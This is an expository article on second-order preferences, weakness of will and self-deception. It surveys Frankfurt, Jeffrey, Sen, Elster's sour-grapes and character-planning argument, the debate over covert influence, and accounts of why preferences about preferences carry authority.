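# Second-order preferences and the rationality of akrasia and self-deception

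## What are second-order preferences, akrasia and self-deception?

A second-order preference, which some writers call a "metapreference", is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, a smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining but wish they preferred abstaining. The preference for smoking is first-order because it ranks actions, while the wish is second-order because it ranks preferences. Philosophers and economists began to study second-order preferences closely in the 1970s, to explain addiction, free will and moral choice better than a single list of wants could.

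Second-order preferences are related to two much older topics, akrasia and self-deception. Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgement. Self-deception is a motivated or habitual pattern of attention, belief and behaviour by which a person avoids an unwelcome truth. The usual view is that both are simply irrational. The social theorist Jon Elster and the philosopher Amélie Rorty, among others, re-examined this view and asked whether such conduct might sometimes help a person to keep going.

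### Wanting to want

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". A preference therefore needs at least two options, whereas a desire can have a single object. The best-known cases in this field concern desires, but they can be restated in terms of preferences without much trouble.

The idea of second-order preferences comes from a 1971 paper by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will. Lecture notes from Pomona College summarize his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire.

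Frankfurt then describes a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving felt like. The doctor wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, and he might sensibly put it out of his own reach before the craving arrives. He has only a second-order desire. A second-order volition is the stronger attitude of wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act. A man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work must already have that desire, since a desire he lacks cannot move him, whereas the doctor may have no desire for the drug at all.

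Frankfurt used three addicts to show what second-order volitions add. All of them have the same physical addiction, and none can resist the craving.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. He tries everything he can think of and takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt says the addict can meaningfully claim that a force other than his own moved him to take it, even though the desire for the drug was in a plain sense his.

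The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he has no view about which one should move him. He may plan skilfully to get the drug and weigh one way of getting it against another, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and perhaps some adults.

Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. On Frankfurt's account his will is not free, because he would act on the craving whatever he thought of it. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

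On Frankfurt's account, a second-order volition need not express a moral view, and a person may form one carelessly or on a whim. The Pomona notes pursue this point by asking whether second-order desires are always what someone really wants. The three cases do not settle the separate problem of why second-order desires should have any authority over the desires they concern.

### Why the divided smoker does not contradict himself

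It can seem that someone who prefers smoking, and prefers to prefer abstaining, must be confused. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a notation that removes the suspicion, in a paper called "Preference among Preferences" in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). Jeffrey took preferences to hold between propositions, which are things that can be true or false. Let S stand for "he smokes" and A for "he abstains". The smoker's first-order preference is then:

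S pref A

This expression is itself a proposition, true of some people and false of others. So it can stand on either side of another "pref", and the smoker's second-order preference comes out as:

(A pref S) pref (S pref A)

The smoker would contradict himself only if he held both S pref A and A pref S. The longer formula means only that he would rather hold A pref S than his current preference, not that he already holds it. Similarly, a person can wish for sunshine without claiming that the sun is out.

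Jeffrey's general theory of decision lets us check the point with numbers. In it, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways it could come true, weighted by the probability of each given that the proposition is true. A person prefers one proposition to another when its desirability is higher. Suppose the smoker is almost sure of his own tastes and sees three possibilities. The figures are invented for illustration.

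| Possibility | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers smoking, and smokes | 0.80 | 4 |
| He prefers smoking, but abstains | 0.18 | 2 |
| He prefers abstaining, and abstains | 0.02 | 10 |

Smoking has a desirability of 4. The smoker could abstain while still preferring to smoke, which scores 2, or while preferring to abstain, which scores 10. Weighted by probability, abstaining averages (0.18 × 2 + 0.02 × 10) ÷ 0.20, which is 2.8, so he prefers smoking. But having the preference for smoking averages (0.80 × 4 + 0.18 × 2) ÷ 0.98, or about 3.6, while having the preference for abstaining scores 10, so he would much rather have the preference he lacks. Both orderings come from the same set of scores. For the smoker as he is, abstaining almost certainly means sitting through a craving, and he would like to abstain without one.

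The arithmetic shows that these preferences are consistent, but not that they are sensible or that they give him a reason to quit.

Jeffrey's formula deals with a single pair of options. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen proposed ranking whole preference orderings. Sen complained that economic theory used one ordering to describe a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what ought to be done and their actual choices. He thought someone with only that one ordering would be a bit of a fool.

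Second-order preferences rank the different ways of ordering a set of possible actions from best to worst. Sen's main example concerns morality. One ordering reflects a person's own welfare, including the pleasure and pain they feel at other people's fortunes. Another leaves that sympathy out, a third records what the person actually chooses, and a fourth is the most moral ordering. A given morality might rank the most moral ordering first, then actual choices, then welfare with sympathy, then welfare without it. Unlike simply naming the ideal, this ranking shows that the person's conduct falls short of it but is still better than plain self-interest.

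Sen noted that a ranking of preference orderings can also express the wish to like vegetarian food more or to enjoy smoking less. A smoker with three options (having a cigarette, having nicotine gum, having neither) can order them strictly in six ways. He might most like to have the ordering that puts having neither first and the cigarette last, and failing that, one that puts gum first. He can then count a move from cigarettes to gum as progress, whereas a simple contrast between smoking and abstaining would count it only as failure. He need not rank all six orderings, since Sen expected many such rankings to be incomplete. Sen also accepted that choices reveal at most the ordering a person acts on, so anyone who wants to know about the others must rely on introspection and conversation.

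### Akrasia

"Akrasia" is the Greek word for lack of self-control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contemporary philosophers mostly apply it to single actions rather than to a weak character. An akratic action is free and intentional but goes against the person's better judgement, which is their verdict, all things considered, on what they should do. For example, a woman with an early train to catch acts akratically if she freely starts another episode of a show while still judging that she should go to bed.

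Plato's Socrates denied that akrasia ever happens. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, he maintains that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open will continue with a worse one. On that view, the woman cannot really think, as the episode starts, that going to bed would be better. *multiplicity self narrative and akrasia* (2014) presents the modern form of the problem as a conflict between two incompatible claims that many philosophers find attractive: people sometimes act contrary to what they think, at the time, they have most reason to do, and every action rests on a judgement about what one has most reason to do. Most philosophers now accept that akrasia occurs and debate what is wrong with it. Donald Davidson, for instance, traced the irrationality to a conflict between two of the agent's judgements, as Tenenbaum explains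 in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*.

The words "at the time of action" distinguish akrasia from a change of mind. Suppose the woman decides, as the credits roll, that she can sleep on the train and may as well stay up. This is not akrasia, because her action now agrees with her judgement, though the shift may be feeble and she may regret it at six in the morning.

The philosopher Richard Holton thought that people ordinarily use "weakness of will" to mean feeble shifts of this sort. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) describes his view that the central cases are failures to act on an intention, particularly when people revise an intention they should have kept. A later paper, *What in the world is weakness of will?*, still distinguishes revising intentions too readily from acting against one's best judgement, but calls it rash to have claimed that only the first matches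 the ordinary notion. It explains that people confuse the two because those who give up their resolutions too readily typically also act against their best judgement. The dispute is partly about an English phrase, but the underlying difference is real, because someone who abandons a plan by rethinking it needs a different remedy from someone who abandons it while still believing in it.

Akrasia also differs from compulsion. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug against his better judgement, but in the example his craving is irresistible, so he does not act freely in the sense that akrasia requires. An ordinary smoker who lights a cigarette against his better judgement, knowing he could have held out for another hour, does act freely. The two are harder to tell apart in practice, because an onlooker cannot see whether a smoker was unable to resist or merely did not, and the smoker may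 be unsure too.

A person's better judgement can differ from their second-order preferences, although in the standard smoker example both are against smoking. The woman with the train to catch acts akratically, yet she may have no wish to be less fond of television. A smoker at a funeral may judge that one cigarette is the best thing for him today, and still wish he were not the kind of person for whom that was true. He has a second-order preference against smoking, but he does not act akratically when he lights up, because he is doing what he judges best.

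### Self-deception

Suppose the smoker has had a cough all winter but puts off seeing the doctor. He skips the health pages and often brings up a grandfather who smoked until he was ninety. When his wife asks about the cough, he tells her it is nothing, and he seems to mean it. In self-deception, a motive or habit directs a person's attention in a way that at least partly misleads him. The smoker would merely be ignorant if he had never heard that smoking damages the lungs, and he would be lying to his wife if he privately expected the worst.

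When one person deceives another, the deceiver knows the truth and the victim believes something false. Taken literally, self-deception puts the same person in both roles, which raises two puzzles.

The static puzzle is about the state of mind that self-deception produces. As deceiver, the smoker believes that he is ill, and as victim he believes that he is well, so he seems to believe and disbelieve the same thing. We would contradict ourselves if we said that he believes he is ill and also does *not* believe it, but we can say without contradiction that he holds two conflicting beliefs. People often do this, usually because they never bring the beliefs together. That explanation fits the smoker less well. His reassuring belief seems to exist because of the frightening one, so it is odd that he fails to notice the conflict.

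The dynamic puzzle is how anyone gets into that state. Deception normally needs a strategy, and the strategy works only on someone who does not know about it. If the smoker sets out to convince himself that the cough is harmless because he fears that it isn't, he knows that he looked for the comforting evidence for that purpose, so it should not persuade him.

Both puzzles are compelling if we picture self-deception as involving two people, a deceiver and a victim. If it is instead a pattern of attention, belief and behaviour, it requires no secret plan and no second, fully formed belief. A man who turns the page whenever he sees the word "lung" may never have formed the belief he is avoiding, and habits of this kind play a large part in Rorty's account. The puzzles may remain, however, because someone who avoids the right pages so reliably seems to have some idea of what is on them.

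Self-deception can also make akrasia disappear. If the smoker persuades himself that cigarettes do him no harm, he may come to judge that smoking is acceptable. He then smokes with a clear conscience and less inner conflict, but he has a false belief about the harm.

### Two standards of rationality

Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the standard of rationality. Structural rationality is coherence among a person's own attitudes, whatever their content. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons and evidence one has. Suppose a walker has read a forecast of storms but believes, for no good reason, that the day will be fine, and judges that she should climb the ridge. If she climbs, she acts on her judgement but ignores her evidence. If she stays at home while still judging that she should climb, she does what the evidence supports, but her action conflicts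 with her judgement.

Philosophers have sometimes conflated these standards. Stroud and Svirsky (2019), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, report that Alison McIntyre later criticized her own earlier work on akrasia for equating what is rational with what a person has most reason to do, and so neglecting the procedural side of rationality.

On most accounts akrasia is a structural failure. Self-deception is usually a substantive one, and also a structural one if the person holds both beliefs. The smoker's conflict between orders of preference need not be either. But whether a person meets these standards at one moment reveals little about how their life holds together. A life that holds together requires stable agency, the capacity to form aims, keep them over time and act on them despite conflict and doubt. A patient who refuses to look at the prognosis may get up and work every morning partly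 because of that refusal. Someone who has talked herself into a ruinous plan may be saved by failing to carry it out. Can conduct that fails one of these standards still help a person remain a stable agent?

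## When is it rational to change what one wants?

A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes can end the conflict by losing the desire or by ceasing to mind it. Both changes leave him with consistent preferences, so we cannot judge by structural rationality alone whether either change was rational. Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that we also need to know how the change came about.

### Thin and broad rationality

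Elster starts from what he calls the thin theory of rationality, which takes people's beliefs and desires as they are and requires only consistency. Their beliefs must not contradict each other, their desires must fit together, and their actions must suit both. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, gives the consumer described in economics textbooks as the standard example. She ranks every basket of goods she might buy and chooses the highest-ranked one she can afford. Her ranking must be transitive, so if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, she must also prefer tea to cocoa. She can satisfy the theory even if her favourite basket contains only cigarettes. Elster also allows a weaker version, in which an action is rational if it is a way to get what the person wants, even if it is not the best way.

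The broad theory also assesses the beliefs and desires themselves. A rational belief must rest on the available evidence, but it need not be true. A walker who relies on a careful forecast is not irrational just because the weather turns. A rational desire must be autonomous, a term Elster had trouble defining, but it need not be morally good. He wanted this middle position because he thought it was too lenient to require only consistency and too strict to require truth and goodness. His requirement for beliefs is close to substantive rationality, as described in the previous section, but his requirement for desires concerns how a person came to have them.

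We can assess a change of preference only with the broad theory. Economists predict what a consumer will buy after a price rise by assuming that her tastes stay the same. If her tastes change too, they can apply the thin theory separately to her old and new tastes. Someone who loves opera in March and despises it in May may be consistent in both months, but the thin theory gives us no way to judge the change itself.

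Mongin points out one partial exception. Economists usually assume that preferences do not depend on what is available, so that a preference for tea over coffee should not reverse because cocoa has sold out. Some of Elster's examples break this rule. But the rule cannot replace the broad theory, because people who deliberately learn to want what they can get would also break it, and Elster thought they might be entirely rational.

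### The fox and the Stoic

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox cannot reach the ripe grapes high on a trellis, so he declares them too green. Elster used the fable to define adaptive preferences, which shift to fit what is available without the person noticing.

Elster took up the fox because of a problem for utilitarianism, which he sets out in the book's title chapter, *Sour grapes*. If a just society is one that satisfies people's wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, because the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced that he will never have them, and it would be perverse to defend his exclusion by citing a preference that the exclusion produced. In a preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton summarizes another difficulty that Elster raised. If people's wants adapted without limit, every policy would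 satisfy them equally well, and the utilitarian would have no basis for choosing one.

Holton also notes that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration. The fox falsely believes that the grapes are sour, and we could criticize him for that alone. A fox who stopped wanting the grapes without being wrong about their taste would be a harder case for a theory of rational desire.

A Stoic or a Buddhist may also stop wanting what he cannot have, but he does it on purpose. He has a second-order preference for desires that fit the world, and he trains himself to have them. Elster calls this character planning. In the fox, a drive changes the desire without his awareness. Elster's chapter opens with a remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who thought that the fox's words would be good Buddhism if he had not reached them through an illusion about the grapes, whereas a Buddhist would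 expose the illusion in the desire. Ulysses left his desires alone and removed some of his options when he had himself tied to the mast to hear the Sirens.

Suppose that the fox and the Stoic can both reach some blackberries. Their rankings, best first, might change like this:

| | Before | After | Second-order preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | Grapes, blackberries, nothing | Blackberries, nothing, grapes | None that guides the change |
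| Stoic | Grapes, blackberries, nothing | Grapes and blackberries equally, then nothing | To be content with what he can reach |

Both new rankings are consistent, and the fox and the Stoic can each eat blackberries without regret. They would act differently only if the grapes came within reach. The Stoic would then happily eat either fruit, but the fox would rather go hungry than eat the grapes, which is a bigger change in his ranking than his situation required.

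Elster suggested that adaptation tends to overshoot, while a character planner can try to match his wants exactly to his possibilities. He also conjectured that adaptation usually downgrades what is out of reach, whereas character planning tends to upgrade what is available.

The second idea is appealing because it seems healthier to learn to love blackberries than to learn to despise grapes, but Mongin found it hard to state in utility theory. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the Stoic first gives grapes 8 and blackberries 5. He could make them equal by lowering grapes to 5 or by raising blackberries to 8. In utility theory, only the comparison between options matters, so both results count as the same preferences. Telling them apart would require a fixed zero, which the theory lacks. We could try measuring both fruits against having nothing, but a Stoic who has learned contentment may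 mind going hungry less than he used to.

Overshooting should be easier to observe, since we could offer the fox some grapes. Mongin credits Elster with coming close to a testable claim, but found that the test was missing. A test would also be difficult to run, because planning and adaptation often mix. A soldier may ask for a transfer to the front in the hope that battle will make him brave. He plans his own character, but relies on a process he does not control to carry out the plan. If he ends up recklessly indifferent to danger, we cannot say whether planning or adaptation went too far. The conjecture therefore remains plausible, but has little evidence behind it.

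### What trying cannot bring about

Character planning assumes that people can change their desires by setting out to do so. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, Elster corrects what he calls an overly enthusiastic use of the idea in his earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens*. He now sees hubris in the belief that one can master one's own soul.

He changed his mind because of what he calls states that are essentially by-products. *States That Are Essentially By-Products* (1983), another chapter of the book, defines them as states that can come about only through actions done for other ends, because trying to produce them prevents them. For example, a man who resolves to be spontaneous at nine o'clock is following a plan, so whatever he does at nine will be planned. Sleep is slightly different. Holton explains that planned spontaneity is conceptually impossible, whereas the obstacle to sleeping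 at will is only causal. Human beings might have been able to fall asleep at will, but in fact most insomniacs who try hard to sleep make things worse.

Elster warned against two mistakes about such states. The first is trying to bring about a state because it is desirable, although the attempt is bound to fail. The second is assuming that someone else's state must have resulted from effort. For example, if we admire a host's unforced charm and conclude that he must have practised it, we are probably mistaken.

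Elster's later book *Explaining Social Behavior* gives a longer list of by-product states, including forgetting, believing, laughing, and desiring to desire, as when a man wants to overcome impotence. The last item shows a limit on what second-order preferences can achieve, since someone may have an excellent reason to want a desire and still find that watching himself for signs of it keeps it away. Elster distinguishes wanting to bring something about from merely wishing that it were so, and he advises people to wish for by-product states but to beware of wanting to realize them. On this view, it can be sensible to wish for a desire even when trying to bring it about is hopeless.

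The limit is less strict than it sounds. Elster says that a person who throws herself into a political cause may find that she has acquired a character, but that she would have failed, or succeeded only by accident, if she had joined *solely* for that purpose. A smoker with a second-order preference to lose his taste for cigarettes might likewise join a running club in the hope of losing it. He will probably stop running if that remains his only interest in it, but he may come to enjoy running, and then the change he hoped for can follow.

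Someone who wants to change his preferences could also ask another person to change them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, mentions a person who fails at shaping his own character and turns to an expert in changing preferences covertly. He makes this decision openly, even though the expert's techniques are covert.

Mongin complains that Elster never settled how far such indirect methods can succeed. Elster seemed torn between a general claim of impossibility and particular cases in which a suitable chain of causes leads to the desired state. Mongin wanted him to classify by-product states more carefully before drawing conclusions about all of them, which seems right. An insomniac who cannot sleep by trying can still get up early and take a dull book to bed, but it is much less clear what someone who wants to be spontaneous could do.

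### What is wrong with the fox?

The fox and the Stoic may both end up content, but Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, gave a reason to criticize only the fox. He argued that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. As Colburn reports the argument, the fox changes his ranking of these grapes without reconsidering what makes fruit good. He still likes ripe, sweet fruit but turns down ripe, sweet grapes. The Stoic revises his reasons along with his ranking.

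This criterion applies to the fox in the fable, but it would not apply if he came to dislike all sweet fruit. His preferences would then be coherent again, even though he formed them only because he couldn't reach the grapes. Colburn rejects Bovens's proposal for a similar reason, because it focuses on the content of the preferences and misses some important kinds of adaptation.

Elster's own answer was that the fox's new preference is not autonomous. He described autonomy as being for desires what judgement is for beliefs, but he could not find a definition that satisfied him. He settled for treating it as a "mere residual", whatever is left once we set aside the desires that irrational processes have shaped. Colburn objects that this is circular, because it explains why adaptation is irrational by saying that it undermines autonomy, and then explains autonomy as the absence of processes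 like adaptation.

Elster suggested some formal tests of autonomy, but Mongin showed that they can conflict in the case of the Industrial Revolution. Elster compares life before it, the industrial society that followed, and a fairer industrial society that people could imagine but not have. Under one test, we may presume that people are autonomous if the thing they most want is out of reach, because adaptation would have weakened the wish. People after the Industrial Revolution pass, since they most want the fairer society. Under another test, which Elster offered only tentatively, a strict preference between two situations should not reverse when the available options change. The same people fail this test because their ranking of the old life and the new one reverses, even though Elster regarded that change as a step towards autonomy.

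The second test is probably too strict. People who have lived in a factory town may have reversed their grandparents' preferences because they learned things about it that their grandparents did not know. Elster separates learning from habit, and asks whether a farmer who returns from the city to the countryside is well informed or merely addicted to country life. The test does not distinguish learning from habit. Mongin adds that the comparison requires people before the Industrial Revolution to have had views about a society they could not foresee.

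Mongin also found a confusion in Elster's account of the opposite of adaptation, in which people want things less when they can have them. Elster's example was a man who longs for Paris when he is in London, and for London when he is in Paris. But this man can leave either city whenever he likes. Since his options are the same in both places, his preference depends on where he is rather than on what he can get, as the fox's does. The fox's true opposite is someone who wants things more because they are out of reach. The distinction affects what would help, since a ladder might restore the fox's desire for the grapes, but the traveller can already reach both cities.

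### Hidden causes and second thoughts

Colburn tries to supply the account of autonomy that Elster lacked. He first shows that Elster's ways of separating the fox from the Stoic do not work. Elster called adaptation a purely causal process, but the Stoic's desires have causes too. Elster also said that adaptation happens unconsciously, but so does getting hungry before lunch, and nobody thinks that hunger threatens our autonomy.

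Elster also said that drives shape the fox's preferences, while second-order preferences shape the Stoic's. Colburn challenges this with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she has a strong second-order preference not to have such disobedient desires. If that preference leads her to suppress her reluctance without noticing, she looks more like the fox than the Stoic. Her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

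Higher-order wishes can be suspect in much smaller matters. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster imagines someone who wants cream cake, wants to stay slim out of vanity, and wishes to be less vain. If the wish to be less vain comes to mind only when there is cake on the table, it probably helps the person give in to appetite, however admirable it sounds.

Colburn proposes that people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to endorse her values if she reflects on them, and her reflection must be free of influences that would take the decision away from her. One of these is covert influence, which occurs when the explanation of a person's preference has to stay hidden from her because it would no longer be the explanation if she knew about it.

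Colburn illustrates covert influence with a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and believe that they want it for its taste. Colburn thinks the fox is in the same position, because he could not go on believing that the grapes are sour if he realized that he believed it only because he could not reach them. In character planning, by contrast, a person can know the real reason for the change. A woman who is always hungry and short of money may deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food, and she can say exactly why she did it. Colburn concludes that adaptation is always covert and character planning never is.

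This criterion is better than any of Elster's, because it does not count ordinary hunger as defective. But it is not clear that a covert cause makes a preference defective. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that Colburn had not shown anything wrong with preferences formed in this way. Bruckner distinguishes the causes of a preference from the reasons that justify it, and what first caused it from what sustains it. Suppose a woman in the cinema learns about the advertisements and still wants ice cream, because it is a warm evening and she likes raspberry. Colburn allows for this case and says that the explanation of her preference has changed. But the evening was just as warm before she found out, and it is hard to see what was wrong with her wanting ice cream then.

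Bruckner had already defended many adaptive preferences as rational, and his test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. In his reply to Colburn, he adds that the person should reflect on both what the preference is for and how it came about. Suppose a runner's knee gives out and she takes up swimming. A year later she sincerely prefers swimming, but has never noticed that her injury led her to prefer it. If a friend pointed this out, she might agree and still prefer swimming. The fox in the fable, however, calls the grapes sour only because he can't reach them, and once he understood this he would have no reason left to call them sour.

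Bruckner's test therefore separates harmless adaptation from self-serving error without requiring people to have planned their tastes. It also suggests how to judge a smoker who stops minding that he smokes. If he stopped minding only because he had failed to quit, and would be dismayed to discover this, his new attitude is like the fox's. If the discovery wouldn't bother him and he would keep the attitude, the test gives us no grounds to call the change irrational, whatever we think of the health risks.

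Friedman's obedient wife is a harder case, because she might reflect on her desires and her upbringing and sincerely approve of both. Colburn's ban on covert influence would not necessarily apply to her either, because her parents may have taught her obedience openly. He claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, and leaves open what else it requires. Both accounts rely on what a person would endorse on reflection, and her upbringing may have shaped that too.

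## Why should a preference about preferences have authority?

Colburn and Bruckner both assume that reflective endorsement carries authority. Similarly, when the smoker wants a cigarette and wants not to want it, most of us tend to think the second desire should prevail, and if he smokes anyway, we say that the craving got the better of *him*. But both desires are his, and it is not obvious why the second should prevail just because it is about the first.

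### Freedom to want what one wants to want

Frankfurt's answer starts from an analogy between two kinds of freedom, which Sider quotes in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. Freedom of action is roughly the freedom to do what one wants to do, and freedom of the will is the freedom to want what one wants to want. A prisoner who would like to go for a walk lacks freedom of action. An addict can walk wherever he likes and still lack freedom of the will, because the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to act on.

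Frankfurt thought that people identify with a desire by forming a second-order volition in its favour. If they act on a conflicting desire instead, that desire can seem like an outside force, as the craving does to his unwilling addict. If Frankfurt is right, the smoker's wish to be rid of his craving has authority because it is his own in a way that the craving is not.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding it to a conflict between desires only increases "the number of contenders". A person could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as Frankfurt's wanton is to his first-order ones.

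Suppose the smoker wants to lose his craving because he hopes to see his grandchildren grow up. He also admires his carefree friends and wants not to be moved by worries about his health. These second-order desires conflict, and he may not mind which prevails. If he does mind, we could credit him with a third-order desire that favours one of them, but then we would have to ask why that desire should count for more than its rivals. A fourth-order desire would raise the same question. If every desire gets its authority from a desire one level up, we never reach one that has authority of its own.

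Frankfurt foresaw the regress in 1971. He joked that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders, but he thought they could also stop without being arbitrary. Someone who identifies decisively with a first-order desire has decided that no question remains at any higher level. Watson replied that this is still arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to go on. If it means more, the authority comes from the person's commitment rather than from the level of the desire. The smoker can commit himself to an action, giving up cigarettes, without first forming a view about his desires.

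Watson's objection is convincing against the idea that a desire gains authority just by being about another desire. A second-order preference may still have authority for some other reason, and several philosophers have tried to find one.

### Wholehearted commitment

Frankfurt returned to decisive commitment in "Identification and Wholeheartedness", which Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, treats as his reply to Watson. There he compared reflecting on one's desires to checking a sum. A woman who adds up a column of figures can check the total, and then check her checking. She can reasonably stop once she is confident that another check would give the same answer. Similarly, the smoker's commitment is decisive if he makes it without reservation, believing that further reflection would not change his mind.

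The smoker now has a better reason than fatigue to stop questioning his wish, but the comparison with the woman has limits. Her confidence is reasonable because the column has a correct total and she has a method for finding it. It is less clear what the smoker would be checking. If he can be right or wrong only about his own attitudes, his confidence is just a forecast of how he will feel. If he can be right or wrong about something else, such as whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the damage, his wish gets its authority from that.

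Frankfurt later turned to satisfaction, meaning that a person has no inclination to change the attitude they have. Because satisfaction is simply an absence of unrest, it does not require another desire. Peeters accepts that both replies end the regress, but argues that they do not provide sufficient grounds for human personhood. Satisfaction seems too easy to achieve. A man might feel no unrest about his wish to quit because it fits everything else he cares about, or because he is too tired and low to question anything.

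*Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* criticizes the model of wholeheartedness as having substantial drawbacks. On this model, a harmonious self is psychologically healthy and a consistent will is ethically ideal. But a woman who is glad she emigrated may want to feel at home in her new country and still be sorry to stop missing the old one. She could become wholehearted by getting rid of her homesickness, but her mixed feelings fit her situation rather well.

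In his later Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) made reason and love central, as sources of decisive motivation and of strict constraints on what we do. Love might help the smoker. If he loves his daughter, he can hardly treat his wish to live longer as one more desire to take or leave. But then his wish to lose the craving matters because he loves her, and that love is directed at a person, not at his own desires.

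### Values in place of levels

Watson instead distinguished wanting something from valuing it, which involves thinking it good or worthwhile. His examples include a squash player who is losing badly and has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player wants to injure his opponent but sees no value in it, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people see some value in what they want but want it out of proportion to that value. A smoker may think the pleasure of a cigarette is worth something, though less than his health, and still want the cigarette more.

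In Watson's account, a person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with their factual beliefs, lead to their judgements about what to do, all things considered. Their motivational system consists of the considerations that move them to act. People act freely to the extent that they can translate their values into action, and Watson thought most of us manage this only some of the time.

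On this account, the smoker usually begins by asking which action is most worth pursuing, not which of his desires he would like to act on. He decides that he should quit. His reasons for quitting are also reasons for wanting his desire to quit to prevail, so he forms a second-order volition. The volition deserves weight because a judgement about smoking supports it, whereas Frankfurt had started his explanation with the volition.

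We could still ask why the smoker's values should have authority over his desires. Watson answers that a person's values make up the standpoint from which they judge anything. People can reject some of their values only by relying on others, and someone who gave up all of them would have no standpoint left. This answer ends the questioning better than a decisive commitment does, because nobody has to declare the matter closed. But it shows only that the smoker cannot reject all his values at once. He could still be mistaken about any one of them, including his disapproval of smoking.

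It can also be hard to tell what somebody values. Watson suggests looking at the principles and ends a person would say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life, if asked in a cool moment free of self-deception. He specifies a cool moment because a desire can influence a person's judgement while it lasts. The smoker may sincerely think a cigarette is worth it, but only while he craves one.

What people say they value may not match how they live. In *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, Jahn and Beck (2023) imagine Barak, a once devoted partner who has become so depressed that he makes no effort to resolve tensions, hardly reacts to his partner's good or bad news, and gives her needs no special weight. He still says sincerely that he values the partnership. He no longer values it if valuing consists in being disposed to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways, but perhaps he still does if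 valuing consists in an underlying mental state that represents the partnership as valuable.

The same doubt applies to a smoker who has praised good health for twenty years and never done anything about it. Watson required a person's values to have considerable influence on their motives, but did not say how much. Without an answer, we cannot tell whether this smoker fails to live by his values or does not have the values he claims.

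### Policies that hold a life together

The philosopher Michael Bratman accepts Watson's objection to a hierarchy made only of desires, and builds one out of intentions instead. According to a review of his essay collection *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the important intentions are self-governing policies, which are general plans about how much weight to give various considerations when deciding what to do. For example, the smoker might adopt a policy of giving his craving no weight when someone offers him a cigarette.

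Bratman explains the authority of these policies by their role in connecting a person's life over time. He draws on the Lockean tradition, in which a person remains the same person because of psychological connections between their earlier and later selves. Beliefs and desires may merely persist, but an intention refers to the future self who will carry it out, much as a memory refers to the past self who had the experience. Policies are especially good at connecting the parts of a life because they are general. If they help to make the smoker one agent from January to December, it is reasonable to say that he is in control when they control his desires.

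This account explains why a passing wish about one's desires has little authority and a settled policy has more. It also ties authority to stable agency. But an objectionable plan can organize a life too. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, argues that an unwilling addict who plans can have stable intentions even though his actions are not attributable to him in the full sense. Such an addict might budget for the drug and arrange his shifts around his dealer's hours, consistently carrying out intentions he hates.

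Bratman could answer that this man has ordinary plans but no policy of treating his craving as a reason. That seems right while he keeps resisting the craving. But if he gives up and adopts a policy of always putting the drug first, that policy will organize his life even more firmly, and it would be odd if this gave his surrender authority.

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a different difficulty, using Bratman's example of revenge. A man may reason that he wants revenge and that a certain act would achieve it. Or he may reason that revenge is justified and that the act would achieve it, without thinking about his desire. Bratman claims that a policy of not treating the desire as a reason excludes both lines of reasoning. The reviewer doubts that it excludes the second, because that reasoning does not mention the desire. Similarly, a smoker could refuse to treat his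 craving as a reason and still smoke because he thinks a cigarette would help him finish a report.

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, considers someone who has a policy of drinking only one glass but prefers a second when the moment comes. He asks why the present preference should always settle what it is rational to do. Even if a policy can sometimes outweigh that preference, the policy might be a poor one, however long the person has held it.

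### Valuing as desiring to desire

Watson made values independent of the levels of desire, whereas the philosopher David Lewis proposed that valuing something is the same as desiring to desire it. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1989) defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that these are conditions of imaginative acquaintance, in which we vividly grasp what it would be like for the thing to be so. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wants to want to abstain therefore values abstaining. He may still be wrong that abstaining is a value, if he would not want to want it after imagining it properly.

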